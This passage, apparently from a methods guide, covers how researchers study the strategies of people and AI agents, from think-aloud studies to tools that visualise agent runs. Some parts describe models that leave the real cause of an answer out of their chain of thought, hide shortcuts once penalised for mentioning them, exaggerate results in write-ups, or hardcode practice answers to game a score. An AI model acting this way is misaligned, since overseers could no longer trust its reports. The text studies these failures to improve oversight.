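The choice of features determines which players look alike. If the researcher counts clicks, Ann and Ben look the same because each made six. If the researcher compares the exact locations in order, another player who uses Ann's method but starts from the bottom of the table will look nothing like her. The useful feature here is each click's distance from the start, which gives 3, 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 for Ann and 1, 1, 1, 2, 3, 3 for Ben, wherever on the map they begin.

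In a similar case from *Explicit Trajectory Diversity for RL-Based Post-Training of LLM Agents* (2026), an agent in a simulated home had to put a spray bottle in a cabinet. All eight runs succeeded and ended with the same four actions: take the bottle, go to the cabinet, open it and put the bottle in. A researcher who looked only at these actions would find a single method, but the list of places the agent visited before finding the bottle shows several routes. Some went straight to the toilet, and others went by way of a dresser. The paper calls these distinct strategies, but a route to one object doesn't show where the agent would look for others.

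The features must also describe the situation in which the solver acted. Ohlsson (2012), in *The Problems with Problem Solving*, explains how Newell and Herbert Simon worked out the rule behind an action. They gathered every situation in which the person took that action and looked for what set them apart. This can't work if the researcher didn't record the feature that prompted the action, such as the clock in the kitchen.

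It is therefore safer to store the raw record and extract features from it afterwards. A good way to choose the features is to write down what each candidate strategy would do and keep those on which the candidates differ. A small trial also helps. *Beyond the Click* (2026) reduced the actions of people searching for information to six labels, and compared results over two pilot rounds before fixing the labels. Early and late records would not have been comparable if the labels had kept changing during the main study.

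### How many runs

One run is rarely enough, even for an AI agent that starts from the same state each time. *Unsatz* (2026), a test of scientific discovery, reran two agents on all 80 problems with new random noise in the data. When an agent had solved a problem the first time, it solved it again in 49 of 70 further attempts. Runs with similar total scores can also differ in which tasks the agent solves. One configuration in *ReFold* solved 39 of 50 tasks in its first run and 37 in its second, but the second run failed five tasks that the first had solved and solved three that the first had failed.

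*SaaS-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on office software, traces such differences to decision points, like which application to open first or whether to retry a failed step. A small difference at one of these points can change the rest of the run. These variations are useful for studying strategies because they show what else the agent might do.

The number of runs needed depends on how rare a strategy the researcher wants to catch. If a solver uses a strategy in a share *p* of its runs, the chance of seeing it at least once in *n* independent runs is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (2026) gives an example in which eight runs have a 43% chance of missing something that happens in one run out of ten. Catching it with 95% probability takes 29 runs, while five are enough for a strategy the solver uses half the time. Measuring how often a solver uses a strategy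 takes more runs than catching it once. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) used 52 runs of each pairing on a single task.

People change their methods with practice, as Siegler's children did, so studying more people is often better than having one person repeat the task many times.

Repeating a run from the same start shows how much the solver's behaviour varies by chance, and changing the start shows what the solver responds to. On the spider's map, the researcher could swap left and right to check that a player who seems to favour one branch isn't just clicking whatever is leftmost. Callaway and colleagues changed the amounts and the arrows on every trial so that nobody could rely on memory. For a language-model agent, the researcher might reorder the files in a folder or reword the instructions without changing their meaning. It is best to change one thing at a time and keep the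 model, provider and settings fixed, because otherwise nobody can tell which change made the difference.

### Recording faults

Faults in the record can easily look like facts about the solver.

| Fault | How it shows later |
|---|---|
| The clocks of the screen video and the key log disagree | A file seems to change before the person types |
| The eye tracker is badly calibrated | The gaze keeps landing just beside the objects (Callaway and colleagues excluded 3 of 31 people for poor calibration) |
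| The log cuts off long tool results | The agent seems to act on facts it never read |
| The log omits sub-agents | Finished work appears with no steps leading up to it |
| The provider updates the model during the study | Runs before and after a certain date form separate groups |
| The researcher discards runs that hit the time limit | Slow strategies look rarer than they are |
| The researcher keeps only successful runs | Every strategy seems to work |

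## Asking the person or the model how it was done

A film of the kitchen shows the cook turning the oven down, but not why. A recording would also miss any layouts a designer may consider and reject without touching the keyboard. Researchers can try to fill these gaps by asking the person or the model. Both usually answer readily, but their answers can be fluent, detailed and wrong. How reliable an answer is depends largely on how the question is worded and when it is asked.

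### Reasons given afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often can't observe what caused their own judgements and choices. When asked for a cause, they report one that seems plausible. Their answers are sometimes right, since plausible causes are often the real ones, but on this view even a correct answer is a guess that a stranger could have made.

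In one of their experiments, passers-by in a shop judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The 52 participants chose the rightmost pair most often, almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody gave position as a reason. When the interviewers asked directly whether position could have played a part, virtually everyone denied it.

People also named causes that had no effect. Nisbett and Wilson had 152 students read a scene from the novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some copies left out a passage about the baby's messy crib. Cutting the passage made no detectable difference to how moving the students found the scene, yet 86% of those who had read it said it added to the impact. Students who had not read it predicted almost exactly the effect that the others reported.

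That last comparison suggests checking any report by asking the same question of someone who never did the task. If the outsider gives the same answer, the solver may only be repeating common opinion.

These experiments don't show how often people's reports are wrong, because Nisbett and Wilson picked situations where they expected people to be mistaken. They also accepted that some shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical paper, argues that sceptics confuse the causes of a decision with the process of deciding, and that only the process is a proper target for introspection. Nisbett and Wilson suspected that shoppers held off on the early pairs out of habit and so favoured the later ones. The distinction is useful for studying strategies, because a shopper who has no idea that position mattered might still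 be able to report looking at the pairs from left to right and waiting until the last one to decide.

Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch individuals giving reasons that could not be true. They showed 120 participants 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. After some choices, the experimenter handed participants the photograph they had chosen and asked for their reasons, but for three of the pairs he used a card trick to hand them the one they had rejected.

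Participants noticed only 46 of the 354 switches (13%) at the time. Including those they said afterwards they had noticed, the total was no more than 26%. The researchers call this failure to notice *choice blindness*. Participants explained choices they had not made with as much confidence, detail and emotion as the ones they had. Some reasons cited a feature of the face in their hand that their original choice lacked. Others fitted only the original choice, as when someone holding a photograph of a solemn woman said they had picked her for her smile.

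These were quick choices with nothing at stake, and people would probably notice if someone swapped a landing page they had worked on for a week. The result is still a warning to interviewers, who tend to believe an account because it is confident and detailed.

### Reports made during the task

The psychologists K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon thought that researchers had been asking people for the wrong things. Their paper *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) starts from the limits of short-term memory, which holds the few items a person is attending to, perhaps four at a time. People can report these items while they are attending to them, and may later be able to recall those that pass into long-term memory. But they can't remember what they never attended to, so they have to infer an answer to any question that requires it. Ericsson and Simon use this to explain the inaccurate reports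 that Nisbett and Wilson collected.

Their account also predicts which steps people can report. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 in their head has to remember 315, the product of 7 and 45, while working out the rest, and can therefore report it. Someone adding 3 and 4 recalls 7 directly, with no intermediate steps to report.

The wording of a question affects whether the answer comes from memory. If a researcher asks "Did you use X as a subgoal?", a person can say yes without remembering anything. If the person describes the subgoal without prompting, it is harder to explain the answer unless they really had it in mind. General questions are also risky. After twenty problems, "How did you do these?" may elicit a memory of one problem, a mixture of several, or an opinion about how one ought to do them. For the cook, the choice might look like this:

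| Question | What the answer may rest on |
|---|---|
| "How do you time a dinner?" | What the cook believes is good practice |
| "Did you count back from seven?" | A memory, or a wish to agree |
| "Why did you turn the oven down?" | A plausible reason |
| "What do you remember thinking just before you turned the oven down?" | A memory of that moment, if any remains |
| "Keep saying whatever you are thinking", before the cook starts | What the cook has in mind at the time |

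The last of these is the *think-aloud* method. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, set out the main precautions, and later experiments have added others. A session can go as follows:

1. Find a setting where talking has no side effects. A chess player who thinks aloud during a match helps the opponent, so researchers give players a position from an unfamiliar game and ask for the best move.
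2. Tell the person to concentrate on the task and say whatever comes to mind, without describing or explaining it to anyone.
3. Practise on something simple, such as 24 × 36. Fragments like "carry the 2" and "one forty four" are what the researcher wants. Complete, tidy sentences suggest that the person has started explaining.
4. During the task, say as little as possible. If the person falls silent, use a neutral reminder such as "Please tell me what you are thinking."
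5. Record the speech on the same clock as the actions.
6. Have a comparable group do the task in silence, to check whether talking changes the results.

### Whether talking changes the method

A report of a strategy is of little use if giving the report changes the strategy. *Do procedures for verbal reporting of thinking have to be reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies comparing people who spoke while they worked with people who worked in silence, with nearly 3,500 participants in total. Thinking aloud had practically no effect on performance (a correlation of −0.03), but describing or explaining one's thoughts improved it. Every kind of reporting tended to slow people down.

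When people perform better while explaining themselves, explaining has probably changed how they do the task. Ericsson and Simon suggest that people who have to explain themselves adopt more orderly methods, because those are easier to describe. A teacher may welcome this, but a researcher who wants to know how the person normally works should not ask for explanations until the task is over.

Thinking aloud can also change performance on particular tasks even when its average effect is near zero. Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989), in *The validity of verbal protocols*, had 24 students do four tasks, sometimes thinking aloud and sometimes in silence. In one task, the students chose the gamble with the higher expected payoff from pairs such as a 32% chance of $6.90 and a 54% chance of $4.30. (The second is slightly better, with an expected payoff of $2.32 against $2.21.) Thinking aloud raised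 accuracy on this task by 20 percentage points. It lowered accuracy by 14 points when students added three three-digit numbers in their heads, and made no significant difference to anagrams or picture puzzles. Averaged over the four tasks, the effect was not significant.

Russo and colleagues speculate that students who knew someone was listening multiplied more carefully instead of using a rough shortcut. If so, talking changed their strategy on a task where Ericsson and Simon's theory predicted it wouldn't. Each of these figures comes from only six students per condition, and the much larger meta-analysis deserves more weight as a general guide, although Ericsson co-wrote it. But it can't guarantee that talking is harmless on a new task, so the silent group is still worth including. Even then, comparing the groups' accuracy would miss a switch to a different method that is equally accurate.

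The same experiment compared thinking aloud with reports that students gave immediately after each problem. Students who could see only their answer made between 25% and 74% fewer statements than those who thought aloud, depending on the task, so they had apparently forgotten a lot within seconds. Students who could see the original addition problem made more statements than those who thought aloud, an average of 13.3 compared with 10.1, probably because they were working some of it out again as they spoke. A researcher who replays the film to help the cook remember runs a similar risk, because the cook may start explaining what the film shows instead of recalling what they were thinking.

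### Why experts leave things out

Experts can be the hardest people to learn from in an interview, because practice has made many of their steps automatic. According to Ericsson and Simon, a step gets roughly ten times faster as it becomes automatic, and its intermediate results no longer enter short-term memory. For example, an apprentice may count three pinches of salt, while a chef who adds salt until the dish looks right tells the apprentice to "season it".

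Experts teaching a clinical procedure left out, on average, 51% of the actions, 71% of the items of clinical knowledge and 73% of the decisions on a full list of 46 steps. When interviewers asked experts to describe the procedure freely, they gave about 20 of the steps. Structured questions raised this to about 31, which still left out a third. Researchers usually compile such lists by interviewing several experts, so the lists omit any step that all of them forgot, and experts may leave out even more than these figures show.

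The structured questions came from *cognitive task analysis*, a family of interview methods for identifying the knowledge and decisions behind skilled work. A common version asks about specific past cases, because general questions can invite people to theorise. Ericsson and Simon cite an early example in which interviewers asked pilots back from combat to recall a time they had felt acutely disoriented, and then to describe what they had seen, heard or felt that brought it on.

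The interviewer might ask the cook about the last dinner that nearly went wrong. The cook tells the story from start to finish. The interviewer then goes back through it and stops wherever the cook could have done something else, asking what the cook noticed, what other options there were, and what a beginner would have missed. Several cooks describe their own cases, and the interviewer combines their answers, since one may mention a step that another leaves out.

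Difficult cases are useful because experts don't do everything automatically. Ericsson and Simon report that experts who think aloud on demanding problems still talk about planning, weighing alternatives and checking, and that this thinking contributes to their superior performance. Near-disasters are also easier to remember than routine work. However, they give a poor picture of that routine work, so the researcher should also watch some of it. A good way to find the remaining gaps is to have a beginner follow the expert's description literally and note where they get stuck.

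### Thinking aloud with hundreds of people

Transcribing and coding speech takes so long that classic think-aloud studies often had only a handful of participants. *Scaling up the think-aloud method* (Wurgaft, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) automated both steps and recorded 640 people thinking aloud as they played the Game of 24. Players must use all four given numbers to make 24 by adding, subtracting, multiplying or dividing. Each participant had up to three minutes for each of ten problems. Another 60 people played without being asked to think aloud.

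Suppose the numbers are 1, 4, 5 and 6, and a player says, "Five minus one is four, four times six is twenty-four, but I've still got a four." A speech-recognition program transcribes this. A language model then writes a short program that turns the transcript into a graph, in which each point is a set of available numbers and each line is an operation:

{1, 4, 5, 6} → 5 − 1 → {4, 4, 6} → 4 × 6 → {4, 24}

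The player has reached a dead end, although 4 ÷ (1 − 5/6) is a solution. If the player then tries something else, the graph branches. The typed answer would not show the dead end or the branch, since the player never entered the failed attempt.

To check the coding, two of the researchers drew graphs for the same 50 recordings and counted how many changes it would take to turn one coder's graph into another's. All seven language models they tested agreed with the human coders significantly less than the humans agreed with each other, although the ranges overlapped considerably for the best three. Wurgaft and colleagues describe the agreement as moderate. They used Claude 3.5 Sonnet for the main analysis because its graphs contained the fewest detectable errors. It coded all 4,947 usable recordings in under two hours for $74, whereas a person would have needed about 816 hours. This makes automated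 coding worthwhile for finding patterns across thousands of attempts, but the transcript is a better source for what one player did.

The recordings suggest that division problems were hard partly because some players didn't think of dividing. Players solved only 20% of the problems that required division, compared with 59% of the others. Among those who failed on a division problem, 47% showed no sign in the recordings of having tried to divide.

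Players set a subgoal, such as looking for a way to make 4 × 6, in only 9% of attempts. They succeeded in 65% of the attempts with one subgoal and 53% of those with none. Players may set subgoals when they can already see a way forward, so this difference doesn't prove that subgoals help. These patterns were also weaker, or not significant, in the graphs from two other language models, which made more errors.

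People asked to think aloud solved 49% of the problems and people who weren't asked solved 53%, a difference that could be due to chance. The think-aloud group took about seven seconds longer per problem, and the same problems were hard for both groups. A bigger weakness is that the researchers had to discard about a fifth of the recordings because they contained nothing relevant to the task. If players go quiet when they are concentrating hardest, or when they see the answer immediately, the remaining recordings under-represent those attempts.

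### Asking a model what it weighs

Language models can also describe a method they did not use. For example, a model can add two numbers one way but report the method taught in schools. To measure how accurate such reports are, a researcher needs to know what the model does. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained preferences into GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini so that they would know what those preferences were.

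They invented 100 characters who each had one kind of choice to make. Macbeth, for example, was always buying a flat. The options differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, and the researchers drew a random weight between −100 and +100 for each attribute. A character chose the option with the higher total

Σ wᵢxᵢ,

where xᵢ is the option's value on attribute i, put on a common scale, and wᵢ is the weight. Suppose Macbeth gives natural light a weight of 80 and quiet a weight of −40, and the other attributes are equal. A flat that scores 0.9 for light and 0.2 for quiet then gets 72 − 8 = 64, and beats one that scores 0.5 and 0.9, which gets 40 − 36 = 4.

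The researchers trained the models on 50 choices by each character, without including the weights. They then had the models make another 50 choices per character and used these to estimate the weights the models had learned. In separate sessions, where the models could not look back at their choices, the researchers asked them how heavily they were weighting each attribute. The models could not guess the weights from common sense, because Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones.

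The reported weights correlated with the learned ones at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini. A correlation of 0.54 means the reports accounted for about 29% of the variation in the learned weights, so they were informative but far from exact. As a check, the researchers put the same questions to the original models, which had not been trained on the choices and so served as outsiders. Their answers correlated with the learned weights at only 0.10 and −0.01.

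Plunkett and colleagues then trained the models on correct reports for half of the characters and tested them on the other half. The correlations rose to 0.74 and 0.75. They also rose for 100 new characters, whose preferences the models had to supply from what they already knew, from 0.46 to 0.71 for GPT-4o and from 0.40 to 0.70 for GPT-4o-mini. The highest correlation found for people reporting their own weights is about 0.8.

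It is unclear how the models did this. They may have had some access to their own processing, or training on the choices may also have taught them to describe matching preferences without introspection. Which explanation is right doesn't matter to someone who only needs accurate reports, but it affects whether the accuracy will carry over to other kinds of process, which the researchers did not test. The researchers also told the models which five attributes to rate and assumed that the models weighed all five. A researcher studying an unknown strategy doesn't have such a list, and the solver might use a different kind of strategy, such as rejecting every flat above a certain price. Both models date from 2024, so the figures may not hold for newer ones.

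### The chain of thought as a report

A chain of thought resembles thinking aloud in that the text comes before the answer. It is also part of the work, because the model uses what it has already written to produce the next words and can build on an intermediate result, much as a person uses notes. But much happens inside the network between one word and the next, and nothing ensures that the text mentions all of it. A chain of thought is also not a readout of that activity, whereas text that researchers generate from a model's internal states is meant to be one.

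The usual way to look for omissions in a chain of thought is to change something that should not affect the answer. Suppose a model answers B to a multiple-choice question, but answers C when someone adds a note saying that a professor favours C. Barring chance variation between runs, the note must have caused the change. If the model now justifies C in its chain of thought using only the facts, without mentioning the note, it has left out what drove its answer. Similarly, shoppers in the stockings experiment talked about quality and never mentioned position. Plunkett and colleagues cite work from 2023 and 2025 that tested whether models mention the main influences on their answers, and note that models do not always do so.

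A model may be better at answering direct questions about a factor than at bringing the factor up itself. The two abilities need separate tests, and the weights experiment measured only the first. A researcher who suspects that a feature matters can therefore ask about it as well as search the chain of thought, though a direct question may suggest its own answer.

Training could make omissions more common. If a developer penalises a model whenever its written reasoning mentions taking a shortcut, the model can avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them. Anyone judging the model by its chain of thought would see the same improvement either way. Plunkett and colleagues report that many researchers consider it unsafe to train leading models directly on their chain of thought, because this could encourage deception.

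To estimate how often a model takes shortcuts without mentioning them, a researcher must detect shortcuts without relying on the chain of thought, for example by checking which files the agent opened. The count will still leave out any shortcuts that this check fails to detect. It also helps to know how the developer trained the model, because a chain of thought that never mentions a shortcut is weaker evidence of honest work if the training penalised such mentions.

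An agent's final write-up needs even more caution, because the agent produces it after the work and it is usually what the reader will judge. Suppose an agent has to make a program run faster and claims a bigger gain in its write-up than its own tests show. If it exaggerates results that anyone can check, a researcher should not trust its description of the method either, and should match every claim in the write-up to an entry in the log. For example, if the agent writes that it compared three settings, the log should contain three runs.

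Asking an agent afterwards how it did a task may reveal less than it seems to. If the agent still has the log in its context, it can work out a plausible method from it, as an onlooker would. A simple control is to give the same log to a different model and ask the same question. If the two answers match, there is no reason to think the agent's answer contains anything beyond what the log shows.

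### Turning an answer into something to test

Even an unreliable report can suggest a strategy that nobody had thought of. The researcher can then test it like any other proposal by working out what else should be true if it is correct. Siegler did this when he checked children's reports against their solution times.

If the cook says "I count back from seven", we would expect to see a list of start times, or at least a pause to work them out, before any food goes into the oven. The chicken should go in about the same length of time before dinner every evening, even if it looks done early. If the cook says "I just keep an eye on things", we would expect more looking and tasting, and start times that vary more.

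A report that conflicts with the film may still be true. The cook may say she goes by the smell of the chicken when she turns the oven down, while the film, which doesn't record smells, shows her turning it down with her back to the oven and for no apparent reason. Before dismissing her answer, the researcher could test it by asking her to cook the same dinner with her nose blocked.

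## Drawing a single run so that its decisions can be seen

A complete and accurate log can still leave its reader with little idea of how the solver worked. In *Atlas*, Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) imagine a researcher who asks an agent why language models do better on some tests, but not others, when they write out their reasoning. By the next morning, the agent has processed more than 120 papers, proposed 12 hypotheses, run 46 experiments and produced 166 reports. It has also narrowed the study from six families of models to two and adopted a scoring threshold that discards partly correct answers.

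Anyone reading the results needs to know about those two choices, but they may take up only a few lines in hours of output, most of which records routine steps such as opening papers and running code. The agent may have set the threshold long before the experiments it affected. The four dropped families are even easier to miss, because nothing in the finished experiments mentions them. The researcher could ask the agent for a summary, but wouldn't know to ask about a threshold they had never heard of.

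### Four ways to draw a run

Any drawing makes some relations easier to see and hides others, so the choice depends on the question.

| Form | Question it answers | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Replay: the steps in their original order | What happened just before and after this moment? | Which of the many steps were decisions |
| Timeline: a bar for each activity | Where did the time go, and when did the pace change? | Why the solver moved from one activity to the next |
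| Tree: the options at each decision | What else could the solver have done? | How later steps used earlier results |
| Dependency graph: a line from each output to the steps that used it | What does this result rest on? | Options the solver never tried |

A timeline of the first cook's evening would show dishes that start at different times and finish together at seven, but not whether the cook chose the order. A dependency graph would show that the gravy has to come after the chicken because it is made with the juices from the roasting tin. If a task forces the same order on every cook, that order is not evidence of anyone's strategy.

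Drawing a run as a tree requires a record of the options that the solver considered and dropped. A film of a cook rarely includes these unless the cook thinks aloud. Wurgaft and colleagues drew such trees, including the dead ends, from what players said during the Game of 24. For a language-model agent, the chain of thought and the messages between steps can supply the dropped options.

### Drawing what depended on what

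An agent's log lists steps by time, so two neighbouring entries may have nothing to do with each other while a third uses a file from a hundred steps earlier. Wu, Castelo and colleagues (2026), in *AgentTrails*, recover these links from the log. Their program collects the strings that identify each output, such as its filename or web address. Call this set K(e) for an output e, and let refs(c) be the strings that a later tool call c mentions. The program draws a line from e to c if the two sets overlap:

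K(e) ∩ refs(c) ≠ ∅

The program stores weaker matches, such as a number that appears in both an earlier result and a later input, as candidates. A language model can then propose corrections, and the program rejects any that contradict the order of events. Exact links, candidates and the model's edits stay distinct, so a reader can see which lines are guesses.

In one example from Wu and colleagues, an agent calculates a frequency for an imaginary hydrogen atom. It computes a constant from several quantities, uses that constant in two energy calculations, and derives the frequency from both results. The graph makes it easy to see that a mistake in the constant would affect every later result. This is harder to see in the log, where the related calls can be far apart. To check the method, Wu and colleagues have marked 234 dependencies by hand in ten runs, but they have not yet given an accuracy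 figure.

In *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026), a second model draws the graph while the agent works, using the agent's report on each finished subtask. Five experts checked seven research runs and judged 101 of 103 steps and 120 of 125 links to be correct. These figures may overstate the method's accuracy if the experts checked only the links in the drawing, because the method is known to leave some out. Late in a long run, it can also attach a new branch to the end of the previous one. Two independent lines of work then look like a sequence, and a reader may conclude that the agent tried the second because the first had failed.

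### A tree of decisions

Before building their own system, also called Atlas, Suh and colleagues interviewed 12 researchers and research engineers who used coding agents daily or almost daily. The agents' runs lasted from under 30 minutes to over 19 hours. All 12 interviewees had trouble reconstructing what an agent had chosen and why. One discovered by accident that an agent had limited a sample to 20 instead of 2,000. Another found that one wrong condition in the code had invalidated a whole experiment, and noticed only because they had the expertise to find the result suspicious. Some had made their own drawings. One built a grid by hand, with brain areas down the side, stages of a task along the top, and a verdict on the hypothesis in each cell.

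Atlas puts the research goal at the root of a tree. Each point below it is one turn of the agent's work, which lasted about five minutes on average in the runs they tested. The branches show which directions the agent pursued, which it deferred (left open for later) and which it ruled out. With invented reasons, the tree for the imaginary night might begin like this:

- **Goal:** find out why written reasoning helps on some tests
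  - **Pursued:** compare two families of models
    - **Pursued:** count only fully correct answers
    - **Deferred:** give credit for partly correct answers, because it needs a new marking scheme
  - **Ruled out:** the other four families, because they cost too much to run

Clicking a turn opens a card that shows what the agent did, what it produced and how the step was meant to serve the goal. A reader can also go through the turns in order.

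The papers, hypotheses, experiments and findings appear in linked views. The reader can arrange them as a list, a timeline, clusters by topic, a table, a plot with two scales, or a graph of which items support, test or contradict which. For example, a reader who sees very few papers in one cluster can check the tree and find that the agent ruled out that topic, and why. A reader who doubts a finding can trace it to its experiment and discover that the agent accepted only answers with the exact expected wording.

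Suh and colleagues compared Atlas with an ordinary workspace that had a chat panel beside a document viewer. Fourteen researchers each submitted two questions from their own work, and an agent running Claude Sonnet 4.6 spent an average of 84 minutes on each question. Each researcher then reviewed one run in Atlas and the other in the ordinary workspace, in varying order, for about 20 minutes each. The chat panel contained the same pursued, deferred and ruled-out options as the tree in Atlas, so the two workspaces differed mainly in how they arranged the information.

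| Median rating | Ordinary workspace | Atlas |
|---|---|---|
| Could tell what the agent decided and why (1 to 7) | 3.8 | 6.0 |
| Could make sense of what the run produced (1 to 7) | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Workload (0 to 20, lower is better) | 12.0 | 8.8 |

All 14 participants preferred Atlas for understanding the agent's decisions, and 13 preferred it overall. Eight treated the unused branches as a source of ideas for what to do next. However, three found it easier to stay oriented in the ordinary workspace, and two of them attributed this to still learning Atlas.

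### Feeling informed and being informed

Those figures all measure what people felt they understood. Suh and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether anyone's account of a run was correct. One statement people rated was that they could tell which directions the agent had considered but not pursued. A screen that labels those directions will score well on it whether or not the labels are true. The runs people reviewed in the ordinary workspace also happened to contain about 39 more items on average, mostly papers, which may have added to the workload.

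*AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) presents an open-source interface with a feed that marks each kind of action differently and a timeline of how long each activity took. To test what people could find out with it, the researchers asked eight people 14 or 15 factual questions about one run in AgentGUI, and a similar number about another run in the agent's standard viewer. Both interfaces held the same kinds of information, and the quiz included guidance on where to look.

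People took an average of 90 seconds per question with AgentGUI and 145 seconds with the standard viewer (p = 0.023). They answered 93% of the questions correctly with AgentGUI and 80% with the standard viewer (p = 0.031). One person scored only 50% with the standard viewer, and without that session the average for that viewer would be about 84%. The evidence is therefore stronger for the gain in speed than for the gain in accuracy, though eight people is a small sample for either.

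These were questions about facts, such as which files the agent wrote and how long it spent on each activity, so someone could answer them all without knowing the agent's strategy. Two of the runs would have made a good test of whether readers understood the strategy. In both, an agent running Qwen3.5-27B had to improve a prompt for answering medical questions. In one run, it wrote the answers to the practice questions into the prompt, scored 100% on practice and got 42% on the final test. In the other, it noticed that it was doing the same thing, rewrote the prompt and got 45% on the final test. A reader who understood the strategies could tell which run was which and predict what would happen to each prompt's practice score if someone replaced the practice questions.

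### Choosing which moments to show

A game-playing agent makes thousands of moves and usually writes nothing about them, so a researcher needs some other way to pick out the decisions. Amir and Amir (2018), in *HIGHLIGHTS*, select the states in which the choice of action makes the most difference. Let Q(s, a) be the agent's expected return, meaning the total future reward it expects if it takes action a in state s and then follows its usual policy. The importance of the state is the gap between the best and worst actions:

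I(s) = max Q(s, a) − min Q(s, a)

Suppose Pac-Man is next to a ghost. Moving to safety has an expected return of 0.90 and moving into the ghost has 0.10, so the importance of the moment is 0.90 − 0.10 = 0.80. In an empty corridor, the two directions might have expected returns of 0.50 and 0.48, so the importance is only 0.02 and the program would probably leave that moment out. The program went through 50 games and kept the five most important moments. It showed each in a clip of 40 consecutive states so that viewers could see what led up to it.

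Amir and Amir showed 40 people clips of two agents at a time and asked which should play on their behalf, paying a small bonus for choosing the better player. The agents had trained for 200, 400 or 2,000 games. The odds of a correct choice were about 12 times as high with these clips as with the first five clips of a run, and 2.4 times as high as with random clips. The opening clips were especially misleading about the best agent, perhaps because it took more risks early on, so someone who watches only the start of a run may misjudge an agent.

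The advantage over random clips was clear for only one of the three pairs of agents, but a second study with 48 people found it for all three. The second study also tested a version that avoids choosing several similar moments. This version raised the odds of a correct choice about fourfold for the two agents that were hardest to tell apart.

Confidence was a poor guide to accuracy. In the first study, on the pair where the selected clips clearly helped, people were no more confident with them than with random clips. Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir (2025), in *SySLLM*, found a similar gap when they compared HIGHLIGHTS videos with written summaries by GPT-4 Turbo. About three quarters of their 192 participants thought the written summary was better for understanding the agent, but people who read the summaries were not significantly better at picking out the right agent from three videos. None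 of the three experts who reviewed one summary accepted its claim that the agent frequently checked for walls.

The HIGHLIGHTS rule finds moments with high stakes, which can be the wrong ones for studying strategy. When two methods work equally well, their expected returns are nearly equal where they diverge. The rule would skip the corridor with values of 0.50 and 0.48, though that may be where one player starts chasing ghosts and another goes for food.

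The rule also depends on the worst action, even if no competent player would take it. If the corridor had a third direction worth 0.02, its importance would rise from 0.02 to 0.48. *I Don't Think So* (2021) uses a version that subtracts the second-best value from the best, which brings the corridor back to 0.02. This removes the effect of bad options but still misses choices between equally good ones.

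Other researchers ran into further problems:

- *Local Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) applied the rule to a small version of Pac-Man and got states right beside the food, where nobody needs guidance.
- *Interestingness Elements for Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes the resulting clips as showing an agent's best performance, and looks for other kinds of moment that also reveal its limitations.
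- *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (2023) tried to show what would have happened after a different action. In states chosen by differences in value, the agents went straight back to their original path, so the two versions looked almost the same.

Amir and Amir add that the values are the agent's own estimates, so a badly trained agent may not recognise a dangerous moment. A researcher who wants to compare strategies should therefore include some typical moments and some where the candidate strategies would lead to different actions. Language-model agents don't normally supply expected returns. A researcher could estimate them by restarting a run at a decision, trying each option several times and comparing the scores, but this soon requires a large number of runs.

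### Colouring what affects an action

A *saliency map* colours the parts of an image that affect an agent's action. One common method blurs one small patch of the image at a time and measures how much the network's output changes. The patches that change the output most get the strongest colour.

A saliency map can suggest a strategy without showing that the agent uses it. In the game Breakout, the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, and a tunnel through the wall lets the ball reach the top rows. If the map highlights the area around the tunnel, a viewer may conclude that the agent has learned to aim at tunnels. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) found 46 claims based on saliency maps in 11 papers, and only three of the claims came with further experimental evidence.

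They tested three such stories by perturbing the game itself:

- **The tunnel in Breakout.** They moved the wall sideways, tunnel included. If the agent aimed at tunnels wherever they were, the colour should have moved with the tunnel at about the same strength. It grew weaker when the tunnel moved left and stronger when it moved right.
- **The score in Amidar.** In this maze game the displayed score lit up almost constantly, as if the agent used it to find its way. The researchers froze the score, reset it, made it random or had it count down. These changes reduced the agent's earnings by different amounts, but the colour on the score followed nearly the same course each time. The map therefore gave little indication of how the agent's play would change.
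- **The enemies in Amidar.** Enemies seemed to light up as they came closer, which suggested that the agent was watching for nearby threats. Over 1,000 frames there was no substantial link between distance and colour, and moving the enemies had almost no effect on it. The researchers had seen a pattern that wasn't there.

The Breakout agent may still have learned about tunnels in certain places, so these results don't prove that it ignored them. Atrey and colleagues also trained their agents with a single method, and agents trained in other ways may behave differently. They recommend using saliency maps to come up with explanations and experiments to test them. The maps also may not help people predict what an agent will do. In *Transparency and Explanation in Deep Reinforcement Learning Neural Networks* (2018), people predicted a Pac-Man agent's moves equally well from saliency maps and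 from plain screenshots.

### When the agent writes the labels

A saliency map measures something in the network, whereas much of Atlas's tree comes from the agent's own words. Atlas prompts the agent to write a "Decision" block and, at some stages, to list two or three deferred options unless only one path was plausible. The runs in the study averaged 22 deferred options each. Some may never have influenced the agent, which could have made them up to fill the list.

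The reasons recorded for decisions can also be wrong. Suppose the cook drew a tree of the evening and wrote that carrots were ruled out because they were too sweet with the chicken, but the film shows the cook finding the carrot drawer empty. An agent could likewise abandon an experiment because a download failed, then record a scientific reason. The tree would repeat that reason, and a reader might mistake it for an independent finding.

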